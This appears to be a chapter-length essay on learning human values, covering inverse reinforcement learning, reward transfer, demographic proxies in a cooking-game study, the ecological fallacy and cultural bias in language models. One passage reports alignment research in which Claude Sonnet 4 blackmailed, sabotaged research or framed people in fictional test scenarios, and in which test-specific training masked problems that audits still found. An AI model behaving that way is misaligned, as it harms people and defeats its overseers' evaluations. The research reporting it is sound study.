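Most methods choose one of the reward functions that fit the observed behavior and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering all of them and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. If the waiter's two reward functions were the only candidates and the machine had to choose one action, carrying the soup could lose up to 7 and leaving it up to 9, so the machine should carry it. If a designer can't accept a loss of 7, the machine needs more evidence before anyone uses it on a dry floor.

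### Watching people in two different worlds

Someone who had also watched the waiter on a dry floor would know which reward function was right. The general result applies when the reward depends on the state and the action, and people choose noisily in the way the program assumes. Potential shaping, the adjustment that leaves behaviour unchanged, then means adding

u(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)Φ(s′)

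to the reward, where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Because P appears in the formula, a change that is invisible in one world may be visible in another. If a program observes experts with the same reward function in two worlds that differ in the right way, the only change that stays invisible in both is adding the same constant to every reward, which never affects what anyone does. The program can then plan correctly in any world with the same states and actions.

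That guarantee requires perfect knowledge of how both experts behave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how badly it can fail without that knowledge. Their example has two states, which could be the floors of a house with a faulty lift. The resident likes being upstairs, but the lift goes to the ground floor three times in four whichever button the resident presses. The resident therefore has no reason to prefer either button and presses them at random, as would someone who hated being upstairs.

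In a second house, the lift usually goes up, but on the ground floor one button makes it slightly more likely to stay there. With unlimited data, this is enough to identify the resident's preference. But if the button raises the chance of staying by only one percentage point, the noisy-choice model, with a reliability of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, predicts that the resident presses it 49.8 percent of the time and that someone with the opposite preference presses it 50.2 percent of the time. A program would need roughly 200,000 presses to tell them apart with any confidence. With fewer, it might infer the reversed reward function, under which both residents look almost perfectly rational. In a house where the buttons work upstairs, it would then take the resident down at every opportunity.

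So the two worlds have to differ by a good margin. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference as an angle. Imagine two sheets of paper that cross along a line, each sheet containing the reward functions that fit one world. Limited data place the true reward function somewhere near both sheets. If the sheets cross at a wide angle, the region near both is narrow, but if they are almost parallel, it stretches a long way from the line. Let θ be the angle, and suppose that under the learned reward function each expert falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most ε̂. The machine's loss in any new world is then at most

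ε = ε̂ / (c × sin²(θ/2)),

where c depends on the problem and on the model of choice. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this limit about 90 times larger.

The constant c can also be extremely small. For the kind of noisy choice that maximum-entropy methods assume, with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, one factor in the limit can be e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this is a worst case and that the true requirements may be milder. In their test, simulated experts crossed a grid where the wind sometimes blew them off course, northwards for one expert and eastwards for the other. When the wind was stronger, the two experts' worlds differed more, and the learned reward function worked better in a south wind and on a windless grid with rearranged controls.

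With a single expert, the guarantee covers only worlds similar to the one where the program observed that expert. This limit applies to the cooking-game agents, because all their training data came from one side of one kitchen. Some of the six new kitchens may be similar enough, but nobody has calculated the angles needed to check. The theorem doesn't cover the donation task at all, because its states and actions are different, so transfer there depends entirely on the researchers' decision about which features match.

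Collecting data in several kitchens would therefore be a sensible next step, but the theorem also assumes that the experts' reward function is the same in every world. That assumption is doubtful for people. Yao and colleagues found that people's priorities change with the topic, and a single sentence from Cronk changed how men played. When behaviour differs between two settings, a program has to determine whether people are acting on the same value in different circumstances or on a different value.

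### Examples and reasons in language models

A reward function represents how much somebody wants something but not why. Some research on language models suggests that reasons help good behaviour carry over to new situations, although it concerns training on text, not observing people. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22 percent of the time.

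The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethics of its decision. The assistant resisted in both sets, so something other than the choice itself must have caused the larger drop. Kutasov and colleagues think it was the reasoning, which is plausible. But to produce that reasoning, they had given the model extra instructions about matters such as honesty and respect for rules, so the responses may have differed in other ways too.

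In a further experiment, which is closer to a test of transfer, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant faced no temptation in these conversations, yet the training reduced misbehaviour in the tests as much as a set of temptation examples 28 times the size. It also gave better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. The quality of the advice was critical. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

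Training on situations like the tests, by contrast, improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Similarly, the program that learned to buy milk on Fridays would do well on any Friday when the shop had milk. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes problems harder to detect without removing them.

Better training data has not solved the general problem. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic also chose the values in these experiments and had Claude write much of the text, so nobody had to infer what people wanted. A program that watches people in a kitchen has no such text. It sees the onion cross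 the bridge, but unless somebody explains why, it has only the equivalent of the plain examples.

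## Ethnic and national labels as stand-ins for values

Oliveira and colleagues call two of their agents "Latino" and "White", in quotation marks. These agents learned from 110 and 190 people, who each played for one minute. To infer a group's values from these people, someone has to choose a label, recruit people who carry it, average what they do, and attribute the average to a culture. A label such as ethnicity, nationality or age is a demographic proxy when someone uses it instead of direct evidence about a person's values.

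### From 110 players to a culture

The researchers counted as Latino anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there. That includes both a student who arrived from Buenos Aires last year and a Texan whose great-grandparents came from Mexico. Many people are also both Latino and White, but the researchers had to put each player in one group. Narrower labels would be more accurate, but each would cover fewer people. If the 110 Latino players came equally from five countries, each country would have 22 players, and chance alone could easily move their average by 0.12 onions per soup, which is more than the 0.10 difference between the Latino and White players.

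Recruitment is a second source of error. The players were people who do small paid tasks online, with an average age of 31, and they may not resemble other people with the same label. The websites may also attract different kinds of people from each group. About half the Latino players were men, for instance, compared with fewer than a quarter of the White players.

Averaging over a group can produce a description that fits none of its members. If half the tenants in a house lend everything and the other half lend nothing, a program trained on the whole house learns to lend half of what people ask for. The cooking-game agents also learned from an average weighted by how many onions each player picked up, so a player who picked up 14 in the minute had twice as much influence on the group's agent as one who picked up 7.

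The last decision is to call the average cultural. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, point out that values have to be shared within a group to form a culture, and otherwise a researcher is probably measuring personality. A minority of unusually generous players can create a difference between two groups' averages even if most of their group does not share their generosity.

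### How far the two groups overlap

Ethnicity's small share of the variation in sharing follows from the published value of F. If B is the variation between the groups and W the variation within them, then for two groups and 300 players,

F = B / (W / 298).

The label's share of the total variation is therefore

B / (B + W) = F / (F + 298) = 11.81 / 309.81 = 0.038,

or about 4 percent. An initial sample of 100 players, which the researchers used to decide how many people to recruit, had given about 3 percent.

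Another way to describe the same result is to divide the gap between the averages by the typical spread within a group. Combining the two groups' standard deviations gives

√((109 × 0.28² + 189 × 0.21²) / 298) = 0.238,

so the standardised difference is 0.10 / 0.238, or 0.42. If sharing followed a bell curve in both groups, the two curves would overlap by about 83 percent. A randomly chosen Latino player would share more than a randomly chosen White player 62 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. A program that predicted each player's sharing from the average of their ethnic group would make errors only 2 percent smaller than a program that predicted the same amount for everyone.

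These overlap figures are rough because the real data are skewed. A bell curve with the White players' average and spread would have a quarter of them sharing a negative amount, which is impossible. A cruder model fits the published numbers about as well. If 28 percent of White players and 48 percent of Latino players gave half an onion per soup, and everyone else gave none, the averages would be 0.14 and 0.24, as in the study, and the spreads would be close to the real ones. A randomly chosen White player and Latino player would then tie about half the time. The Latino player would share more in 35 percent of pairs, and the White player in 15 percent. No player would behave like the average of either group. The study's data are online, so anyone could check how close this model is to the truth.

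The difference remains statistically significant despite the skew. Because the smaller group also has the larger spread, a standard analysis of variance is slightly too likely to find a difference. In a test that allows for this, calculated from the published averages, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is still roughly one in a thousand.

A difference of this size can also matter to someone planning for a total. If everyone cooked at the same speed, Latino players would share about 240 onions per thousand soups and White players about 140. But the label would be of very little use in predicting what one particular player would do with an onion.

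### Men, women and the ethnic difference

Of the White players, 77.9 percent were women, compared with 51.8 percent of the Latino players. According to an appendix to the study, men shared more in round 1, and the effect of gender was double that of ethnicity. Gender is therefore a confounder. The proportion of women differs between the groups and gender also affects sharing, so part of its effect can be mistaken for an effect of ethnicity.

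A short calculation gives an idea of how large that part is. Let e be the ethnic difference among players of the same gender, and g the difference between men and women of the same ethnicity. Men made up 48.2 percent of the Latino group and 22.1 percent of the White group, so

0.10 = e + (0.482 − 0.221) × g = e + 0.261g.

If g is twice e, then e is 0.066 and g is 0.13. About a third of the gap between Latino and White players would then come from the higher proportion of men among the Latino players. (The appendix is not clear about the units. If men shared twice the original gap more than women, or 0.20, gender would account for half of it. The appendix also says that men were "about 10% more" altruistic, which would make gender almost irrelevant if it means a tenth more onions.)

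Statistical adjustment removes this part. In effect, it compares Latino women with White women and Latino men with White men, then combines the two comparisons using the same mix of men and women for both groups. The figures below, in onions per soup, come from the calculation above.

| Group | Women | Men | Average with the group's own mix | Average with the mix of all 300 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
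| White | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Latino | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, so the imbalance between men and women does not fully explain the ethnic difference. In the researchers' analysis, which adjusted for gender, age and political orientation, the Latino players still shared significantly more.

However, researchers can adjust only for what somebody recorded. Perhaps the men had played more video games, so they found the controls easier and had time to spare for the bridge. If so, the ethnic groups might also differ in their experience with games, and adjusting for gender would capture only some of that difference. Researchers can also adjust for too much. If a tradition of generosity reaches people mainly through their church, adjusting for churchgoing will remove part of the culture the researchers wanted to measure.

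The team did not correct for gender when training the agents, so one agent learned mostly from women and the other from a nearly even mix. Some of the difference between their reward values for helping the other chef, 0.08 and 0.27, may therefore be due to gender. The researchers could have fixed this simply by weighting the average behaviour that each agent learned to match, counting each recording by a White man 1.43 times and each by a White woman 0.88 times, with similar weights for the Latino players.

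In the table, men shared about 0.15 more onions per soup than women overall, so agents trained separately on men and women should have differed more than the agents trained on the ethnic groups did. Probably no one would present that difference as evidence that men have a more altruistic culture. The gender difference looks like a puzzle, while the ethnic one looks like a cultural value, because the researchers had a theory about ethnicity before they began.

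### Why the researchers expected a difference

The theory distinguishes individualist cultures, which emphasise personal achievement and autonomy, from collectivist ones, which emphasise the harmony and welfare of the group. Oliveira and colleagues describe Latinos in the United States as more collectivist than Whites and more inclined to see themselves as connected to others, which psychologists call an interdependent self. They therefore predicted that Latino players would be more generous.

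One of the works they cite for the collectivism of Latinos casts doubt on the rest of the argument. In *Outside the "Cultural Binary"*, Krys, Vignoles and colleagues (2022) agree that Latin American societies hold collectivist values at least as strongly as East Asian ones, but dispute the assumption that collectivist societies produce interdependent selves. They combined four international projects in which people rated descriptions of themselves. In the three that used the same standard questionnaire, people in Latin America described themselves as more independent than people in East Asia did, and more independent than people in the United States, Canada, Australia and north-western Europe.

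The fourth project measured seven ways of being independent. The one closest to the cooking game is how people handle conflicting interests, with self-interest at one end and commitment to others at the other. Latin American samples leaned further towards self-interest than Western ones, but they were also more open to other people's influence when making decisions, so they were not more independent in every way. Krys and colleagues suggest that herding, a history of frontier settlement and the ease of changing one's friends may all have encouraged independence. Only 3 percent of the locations in published research on the subject were Latin American. The team had heard respected colleagues say that such results "cannot be right", and Latin American researchers had told the team that journals often reject papers reporting such results.

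Psychologists have not settled the matter. Salvador et al. (2025) note in *Self-Enhancement in Latin America* that researchers usually describe Latin Americans as interdependent, but also find that they value uniqueness and self-interest. An earlier paper by Salvador, which the Washington team also cites, argues that their interdependence is emotionally expressive. People who build relationships through open warmth might well be friendly to a chef they don't know. But all of this research concerns Latin America, and the players lived in the United States, where some of their families may have been for generations.

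A second gap in the argument is the step from collectivism to generosity. By Hofstede's definition, people in a collectivist culture belong to tight groups that protect them in return for loyalty. That gives them a reason to help a cousin, but no obvious reason to help a stranger in another kitchen.

*Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*, an essay by the psychologist Thomas Talhelm published by the Association for Psychological Science, argues that researchers have confused collectivism with warmth. Questionnaires from the 1990s asked whether people agreed with statements such as "I like sharing little things with my neighbors." In the combined results, Americans came out as more collectivist than people in Japan, the Philippines and Tanzania. Questions about duties to particular people, such as keeping ageing parents at home, produced the expected pattern. Strong ties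 can also make people wary. Talhelm and his colleagues asked people in China and the United States to imagine what would happen after an eager co-worker offered to look over an important project. In China, 38 percent of the responses expressed suspicion of bad intentions, compared with 16 percent in the United States.

Talhelm's team has since tested the distinction in 100 cultures, in a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Downes (2026), in a commentary on *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth*, they separate "responsibilism", which stresses duties to close groups such as the family, from "warm fuzzy" collectivism, which extends goodwill to wider groups and strangers. The second kind is more common in individualist cultures. Downes finds the terms loaded, which is a fair complaint about "warm fuzzy". But if the distinction holds, duty-based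 collectivism gives no reason to expect a player to send more onions to a stranger. *Individualism–Collectivism*, a reconstruction of Hofstede's measure, also finds that more individualist societies are not more selfish.

None of this changes what the players did, but the theory was the main reason to expect the result to hold beyond these 300 people and this game. Without the theory, the case for calling the difference a Latino value rests on one round of play that the researchers have not yet repeated with other people.

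### Differences between societies and within them

Societies do differ in generosity. Oliveira and colleagues cite as evidence a global study of economic preferences by Falk and colleagues (2018) and experiments in 15 small-scale societies by Henrich and colleagues (2005). In the experiments by House and colleagues, American adults shared far more often than Shuar and Hadza adults. The United States had the highest individualism score in Hofstede's original rankings, so this result does not fit the expectation that individualism makes people less generous.

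People's stated values vary less between countries than these experiments might suggest. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three sets of surveys, the largest covering almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Values related to autonomy, competence and relationships ranked high nearly everywhere. Only conformity fit the pattern expected of a value that is shared within a culture and distinguishes it from others. These findings could be consistent with the experiments if most people everywhere think helping others is important, but communities differ in their norms about whom to help, when and how much.

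Taras and colleagues gathered 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework, which covers values such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. About 80 percent of the variation in values lay within countries and about 20 percent between them. Hofstede himself found that country explained only 4.2 percent of the variation in survey answers. Much of the difference probably arises because Taras and colleagues compared the averages of whole samples, in which individual differences largely cancel out, while Hofstede compared individual answers. Hofstede's figure is the relevant one for predicting one person's values, and it is close to the 4 percent that ethnicity explained in the cooking game.

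Taras and colleagues argue that a country can stand in for a culture only if its people have similar values and those values differ from the values of people elsewhere. Ethnicity in the cooking game meets neither condition well. Yao and colleagues found something similar in East Asia, where demographic groups within a community differed almost as much as the communities themselves did. Taras and colleagues conclude that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries. For example, a company's mailroom may have a very different culture from its executive suite.

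### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about their groups. Its simplest form is to treat a group's average as a description of each member. A less obvious form is to assume that a relationship between group averages also holds among individuals.

Suppose two houses have two tenants each. In one, Ana scores 1 for her sense of family duty and does 3 favours a month for strangers, while Ben scores 3 and does 1. In the other, Carla scores 3 and does 5 favours, while Dev scores 5 and does 3. The first house averages 2 on both measures and the second averages 4, so the house with the higher average for duty also has the higher average for favours. Yet within each house, the tenant with the stronger sense of duty does fewer favours, and across all four people the two measures are uncorrelated.

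Averages also make groups look further apart than their members are. Krys and colleagues report that Latin American countries exceeded Western ones in independence by more than 1.4 standard deviations of country averages. Individuals vary much more than country averages do, so the same gap would be far smaller if measured in standard deviations of individuals.

*Fashion Founded on a Flaw (2013)* criticises a literature for this mistake, and calls it invalid to describe individuals, consumer groups or organisations on the basis of national portraits. Some of that criticism applies to the Washington team's expectation about its players, which drew partly on descriptions of entire societies, but not to the team's finding, which came from observing the players themselves. A company would repeat the mistake if it installed the Latino-trained agent in somebody's home because the owner's surname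 was García. Even if the agent accurately summarised 110 people, it might be unrelated to what García wants.

### Evidence about the person

Instead of a label, a model can use evidence about the individual. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared how well several kinds of evidence predict a person's judgements, such as whether a comment is hate speech or what they think about a political question. A language model predicted a person's ratings after receiving either nothing about them, their demographic details, some of their past ratings, or a value profile, which is a short description of their values that another language model had written from those past ratings.

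The profiles are written in ordinary language, and they change the predictions in ways that make sense. Given a profile that stressed individual liberty, the model predicted a 92 percent probability that the person would call refusing a vaccine moral, while a profile that put the collective good first led it to predict a 94 percent probability that the person would call the refusal immoral.

The researchers compared the kinds of evidence by how much each one reduced a penalty for poor predictions. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. Suppose p is 50 percent without any information, so the penalty is 0.69. If past ratings raise p to 60 percent, they reduce the penalty by 0.18, to 0.51. A profile that raises p to 57 percent reduces it by 0.13, about 72 percent as much as the ratings do.

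Past ratings generally gave the best predictions, followed by value profiles, which kept more than 70 percent of the useful information in the ratings on each of the four large datasets. Three of those datasets included demographic details. On two of them, using all of a person's demographic details improved predictions only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. On the third, OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, demographics predicted better than the profiles did because they included political affiliation. People choose their politics largely because of what they value, but they don't choose their ancestry, so political affiliation is a more direct, though still rough, indication of their values.

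Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups without using demographic details. A program chose a few of 100 value profiles so that assigning each person to the best-fitting one gave the best predictions overall. On a dataset of judgements about offensive chatbot conversations, two such groups predicted people's ratings better than grouping them by country. The two groups differed mainly in how much offensive language they would tolerate. With four groups, the divisions cut almost evenly across all the demographic categories. On OpinionQA, four groups did better than grouping by political ideology, but they largely reproduced ideology, and one consisted almost entirely of conservatives.

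The comparison favours the profile groups because the program placed each new person using some of that person's own ratings, while a demographic group comes from a form the person filled in. So the result mainly shows that a little evidence about a person is more useful than a label. It is weaker evidence on whether one way of grouping people is better than another. A profile is also a guess because, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, several sets of values may fit the same ratings, and the language model may choose one arbitrarily. The raters also made their judgements on a screen, with no consequences for themselves.

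The cooking-game data would allow a similar test on behaviour, checking whether a player's sharing in round 1 predicts their sharing in round 3 better than their ethnicity does. The fairest group to use would be the half of the players who received no help between those rounds. The study does not report this comparison.

A program that has only just met somebody has no past behaviour to go on, and here a label can be of some use as a starting guess. (In the rating experiments, profiles and demographics together generally gave the best results.) The question is how quickly the program should abandon it. Suppose Latino players pass on 21 percent of their onions on average and White players 13 percent, which roughly matches the study. Suppose also that the program gives the group average as much weight as four onions' worth of evidence about the player. Its prediction for the next onion is then

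(4 × group average + onions shared) / (4 + onions observed).

Before the player has done anything, the label changes the prediction by 8 percentage points. After ten onions, about a minute of play, a player who has shared five gets a prediction of 42 percent if Latino and 39 percent if White. A player who has shared none gets 6 percent if Latino and 4 percent if White. The label now changes the prediction by about 2 points, while sharing five onions rather than none changes it by 36. The weight of four is an assumption. It should be lower the more people with the same label differ from one another, so that the program stops relying on the group average sooner.

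Designers still have a reason to record ethnic and national labels even if their programs never use them for prediction. An agent trained on all 300 players together would have learned from an average of about 0.18 onions per soup, which is closer to the White players' 0.14 than to the Latino players' 0.24 because more White players took part. Nobody could have noticed this without the labels.

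## What language models absorb, and how group labels become stereotypes

Oliveira and colleagues could count the people their agents learned from. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast body of text, and most of the people who wrote it left no record of who they were. The model picks up values without being given a list of them, first by learning to predict what people write and then by learning which answers raters prefer.

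In the first stage, the model gives a probability to each possible next word of a passage. Training applies the same −ln(p) penalty that Sorensen and colleagues used, but p is now the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 100 texts describe a widow who can no longer live alone. In 70 of them she moves in with her children, and in 30 she moves to a care home. A model that gives these continuations 70 and 30 percent has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives them 99 and 1 percent has an average penalty of 1.39, almost all of it from the 30 care home texts. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text.

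Those proportions depend on who wrote the training text. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the models' cultural assumptions to training mainly on English text from the internet. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that 37 percent of the world's population has never been online, and that cultures with a mainly oral tradition leave little text for models to learn from.

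In the second stage, developers fit a reward function to raters' comparisons and train the model to produce answers that score well. This can lead the model to always give an answer that only a majority of raters prefer. If 70 percent of raters prefer the answer in which the children take their mother in, the choice formula with β = 1 assigns that answer ln(70/30), or about 0.85, more reward than the other. A model that only maximised reward would then give it every time. Developers usually limit how far this stage can move the model from its earlier predictions, so the real effect is weaker.

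IRL produces a reward function that describes the people observed, such as the 0.17 for the player with the hundred onions. A language model instead consists of billions of weights that predict words, and none of them is labelled "duty to parents". The reward function from the second stage is explicit, but it scores answers, and it combines all the raters' preferences as if they came from one person. Researchers therefore have to question a language model to find out which values its answers favour.

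An older approach taught norms from a small, chosen set of stories. *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories* (Nahian, 2023) trained classifiers on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip that contrasts a badly behaved boy with a well-behaved one. Agents in text-based games then received two rewards, one for doing the task and one for behaviour classified as normal. Designers could see exactly where the agents' norms came from, but the only source was one comic strip.

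*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) uses stories to test language models. It compares the morals that people and models drew from stories in 14 combinations of language and culture. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that were close in meaning to the human ones and that human judges preferred. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and relied on a narrower set of widely shared values.

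### Whose answers the defaults resemble

Researchers usually measure a model's default values by giving it survey questions that people in many countries have already answered. They often plot the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries along two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation.

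In 2024, Tao and colleagues reported that five GPT models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a map of cultural values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused to answer so many questions that the researchers couldn't place them. The other ten fell in the self-expression half of the map.

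Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text fully explains this. The three Qwen models they tested, which a Chinese company trained heavily on Chinese text, also fell in the self-expression half, as did another Chinese model. Their objection is reasonable, but the test is weak because they asked every question in English, and a model trained on Chinese may also have learned from a lot of English text.

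Language models' default judgments of everyday behaviour seem closer to the models' own estimates of American opinion than to what Americans actually say. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who had judged 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in 10 situations each. When the researchers asked four models for ratings without naming a society, three gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers ranked the societies by how similar their actual ratings were to each model's default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

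Naming a country usually moves a model's answers towards those of people in that country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The models generally placed each country close to its latest surveyed position, though their placements lagged it by several years. They did worse on history, capturing only part of the change since about 1999 and rarely reproducing a country's reversals of direction.

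An outdated picture of a group can become a stereotype. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' answers to personal dilemmas with survey results from ten countries. Overall, the models' answers were more individualist than the survey results, most strongly for Nigeria. The one exception was Japan, for which the answers were more collectivist. The study attributes this to traditional stereotypes of the country.

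### How wording and language move the scores

A single point on the map makes a model's position look much more certain than it is. Nguyen and Ahmad asked models the same questions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but hardly moved a small Qwen model. They also found that, for 42 percent of the combinations of model and question, the variation in a model's answers from rewording and repetition was larger than the differences between models.

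That figure makes it risky to call one model more Western than another. It is less informative about the lean they share, because models that all lean the same way will differ little from one another, so even modest noise will exceed the differences. A separate problem is that Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer any version of the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among the questions that best distinguish countries.

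*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 225 scenarios, each offering two defensible choices. Changing the topic or the model's assigned role shifted the scores of 20 models by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. Such scores may not predict what a model does. *GYROval* cites a study by Kovač and colleagues in which models' stated values correlated only weakly (below 0.3) with their behaviour in a donation task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording moderately affected models' answers to a values questionnaire but hardly changed their decisions in concrete scenarios.

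The language of a question also affects a model's answer, but it is a poor substitute for naming a culture. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position models treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. However, if the positions in two languages differ on one topic, they may agree or differ in the opposite direction on another. Eriksson and colleagues had a clean test case because participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

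Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, looked more closely at Arabic, using JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option and writes no text. They asked it to answer survey questions as various Saudis and Americans, and also without describing anyone. On a scale from its average answers as an American (0) to its average answers as a Saudi (1), its answers with no one described were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, so asking in Arabic did not make them more Saudi. In English, changing the description from American to Saudi moved the answers 87 percent of the distance between the countries' published scores, compared with only 62 percent in Arabic. Most of that shortfall was associated with the Arabic wording of the survey questions, and translating the instructions and the description of the person made little difference. The answers also moved in directions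 that the published scores don't support, so the 87 percent measures movement towards the Saudi scores, not accuracy.

### A profile, a conversation or nothing

A company that wants its chatbot to suit a particular user might tell the model the user's age, education and region. Researchers call this demographic conditioning. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps the individual. Under three conditions, they had seven models predict the answers of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents to 55 of the survey's questions, five from each of 11 subject areas.

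In the first condition, the model received no information about the respondent. In the second, it received a profile listing the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. In the third, it received a simulated conversation about careers or investments. GPT-5 played the user, working from the respondent's demographic profile, and another model played the chatbot.

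The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over all 1,000 people. Much of this correlation arises because nearly everyone rates certain things high and others low, so a model with no information about any of the people can still reach 0.60.

Their second measure, the homogenisation rate, is the share of people whose predicted answers are closer to the centre of their demographic group than their real answers are. The centre is the group's median answer to each question. Suppose a woman answers two questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median in her age group is 3 on both. She answers 5 and 2, so her distance from the centre is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. If the model predicts 4 and 3, the predicted distance is 1, so she counts as homogenised. If it predicts 1 and 5, the distance is 2.83, so she doesn't, even though the predictions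 are off by four points and three points.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the model's prediction with the answers of another real person from the same group. Two randomly chosen people are equally likely to be nearer the centre, so this human baseline is about 50 percent.

The table gives the results, averaged over the two kinds of conversation. The last column is the size of the differences between groups in the model's answers divided by their size in people's answers, so a number above 1 means the model exaggerated the differences.

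| Model | Accuracy: nothing | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: conversation | Homogenised: profile | Homogenised: conversation | Group differences: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.77 |
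| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 1.46 |

Profiles improved accuracy in five of the seven models, and in all five the homogenisation rate was above the human baseline. Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to measure how close the predictions came to the centres of random groups. In those five models, the predictions were closer to the centres of people's real groups than expected by chance for all six labels. They conclude that the models gained accuracy by replacing individuals with demographic prototypes, and call this "alignment by stereotyping". Homogenisation fell in every model when conversations were used instead of profiles.

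### What a good guesser would do

Any sensible predictor would do some of this. Suppose five people share a label, and their answers to a question are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a predictor knows only the label, guessing 3 for everyone gives an average squared error of 2, but it homogenises everyone who isn't already at the centre. Guessing the answer of a randomly chosen member instead would match the human baseline and double the average squared error to 4.

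Good guessing therefore produces a rate above 50 percent when information is missing, and the rating experiments of Sorensen and colleagues showed that demographic labels usually leave out most of the information. The study also encouraged such guesses by requiring the models to choose a single option for each question. They could not answer, for example, that 40 percent of similar people would say 2 and 30 percent would say 5.

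This explains why profiles both raised accuracy and pulled answers towards the centre. It also suggests a simpler explanation for what Zhong and colleagues call a scaling paradox. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was more accurate with profiles and homogenised the answers of more people, as one would expect if it was better at estimating what a group typically says.

It also changes the meaning of the result for conversations. GPT-5 had invented everything in the conversations beyond the demographic details, so they contained nothing about the respondents' real values. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8 to 32.4 percent as its answers became more varied, but this doesn't show a move from stereotypes to individuals, because moving away from the group's centre could bring predictions closer to the real person only by luck. GPT-5.1 was slightly less accurate with a conversation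 than with no information at all. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate of all with profiles, and Zhong and colleagues describe its behaviour as consistent with random noise.

They also tried 80 real conversations from PRISM. In three of the four models, the answers were further from the group centres when the model read a conversation than when it read a profile. This is better evidence that conversations help, because real ones can reveal something about a person. But they again measured distance from the centre, not whether the answers came closer to what those 80 people thought.

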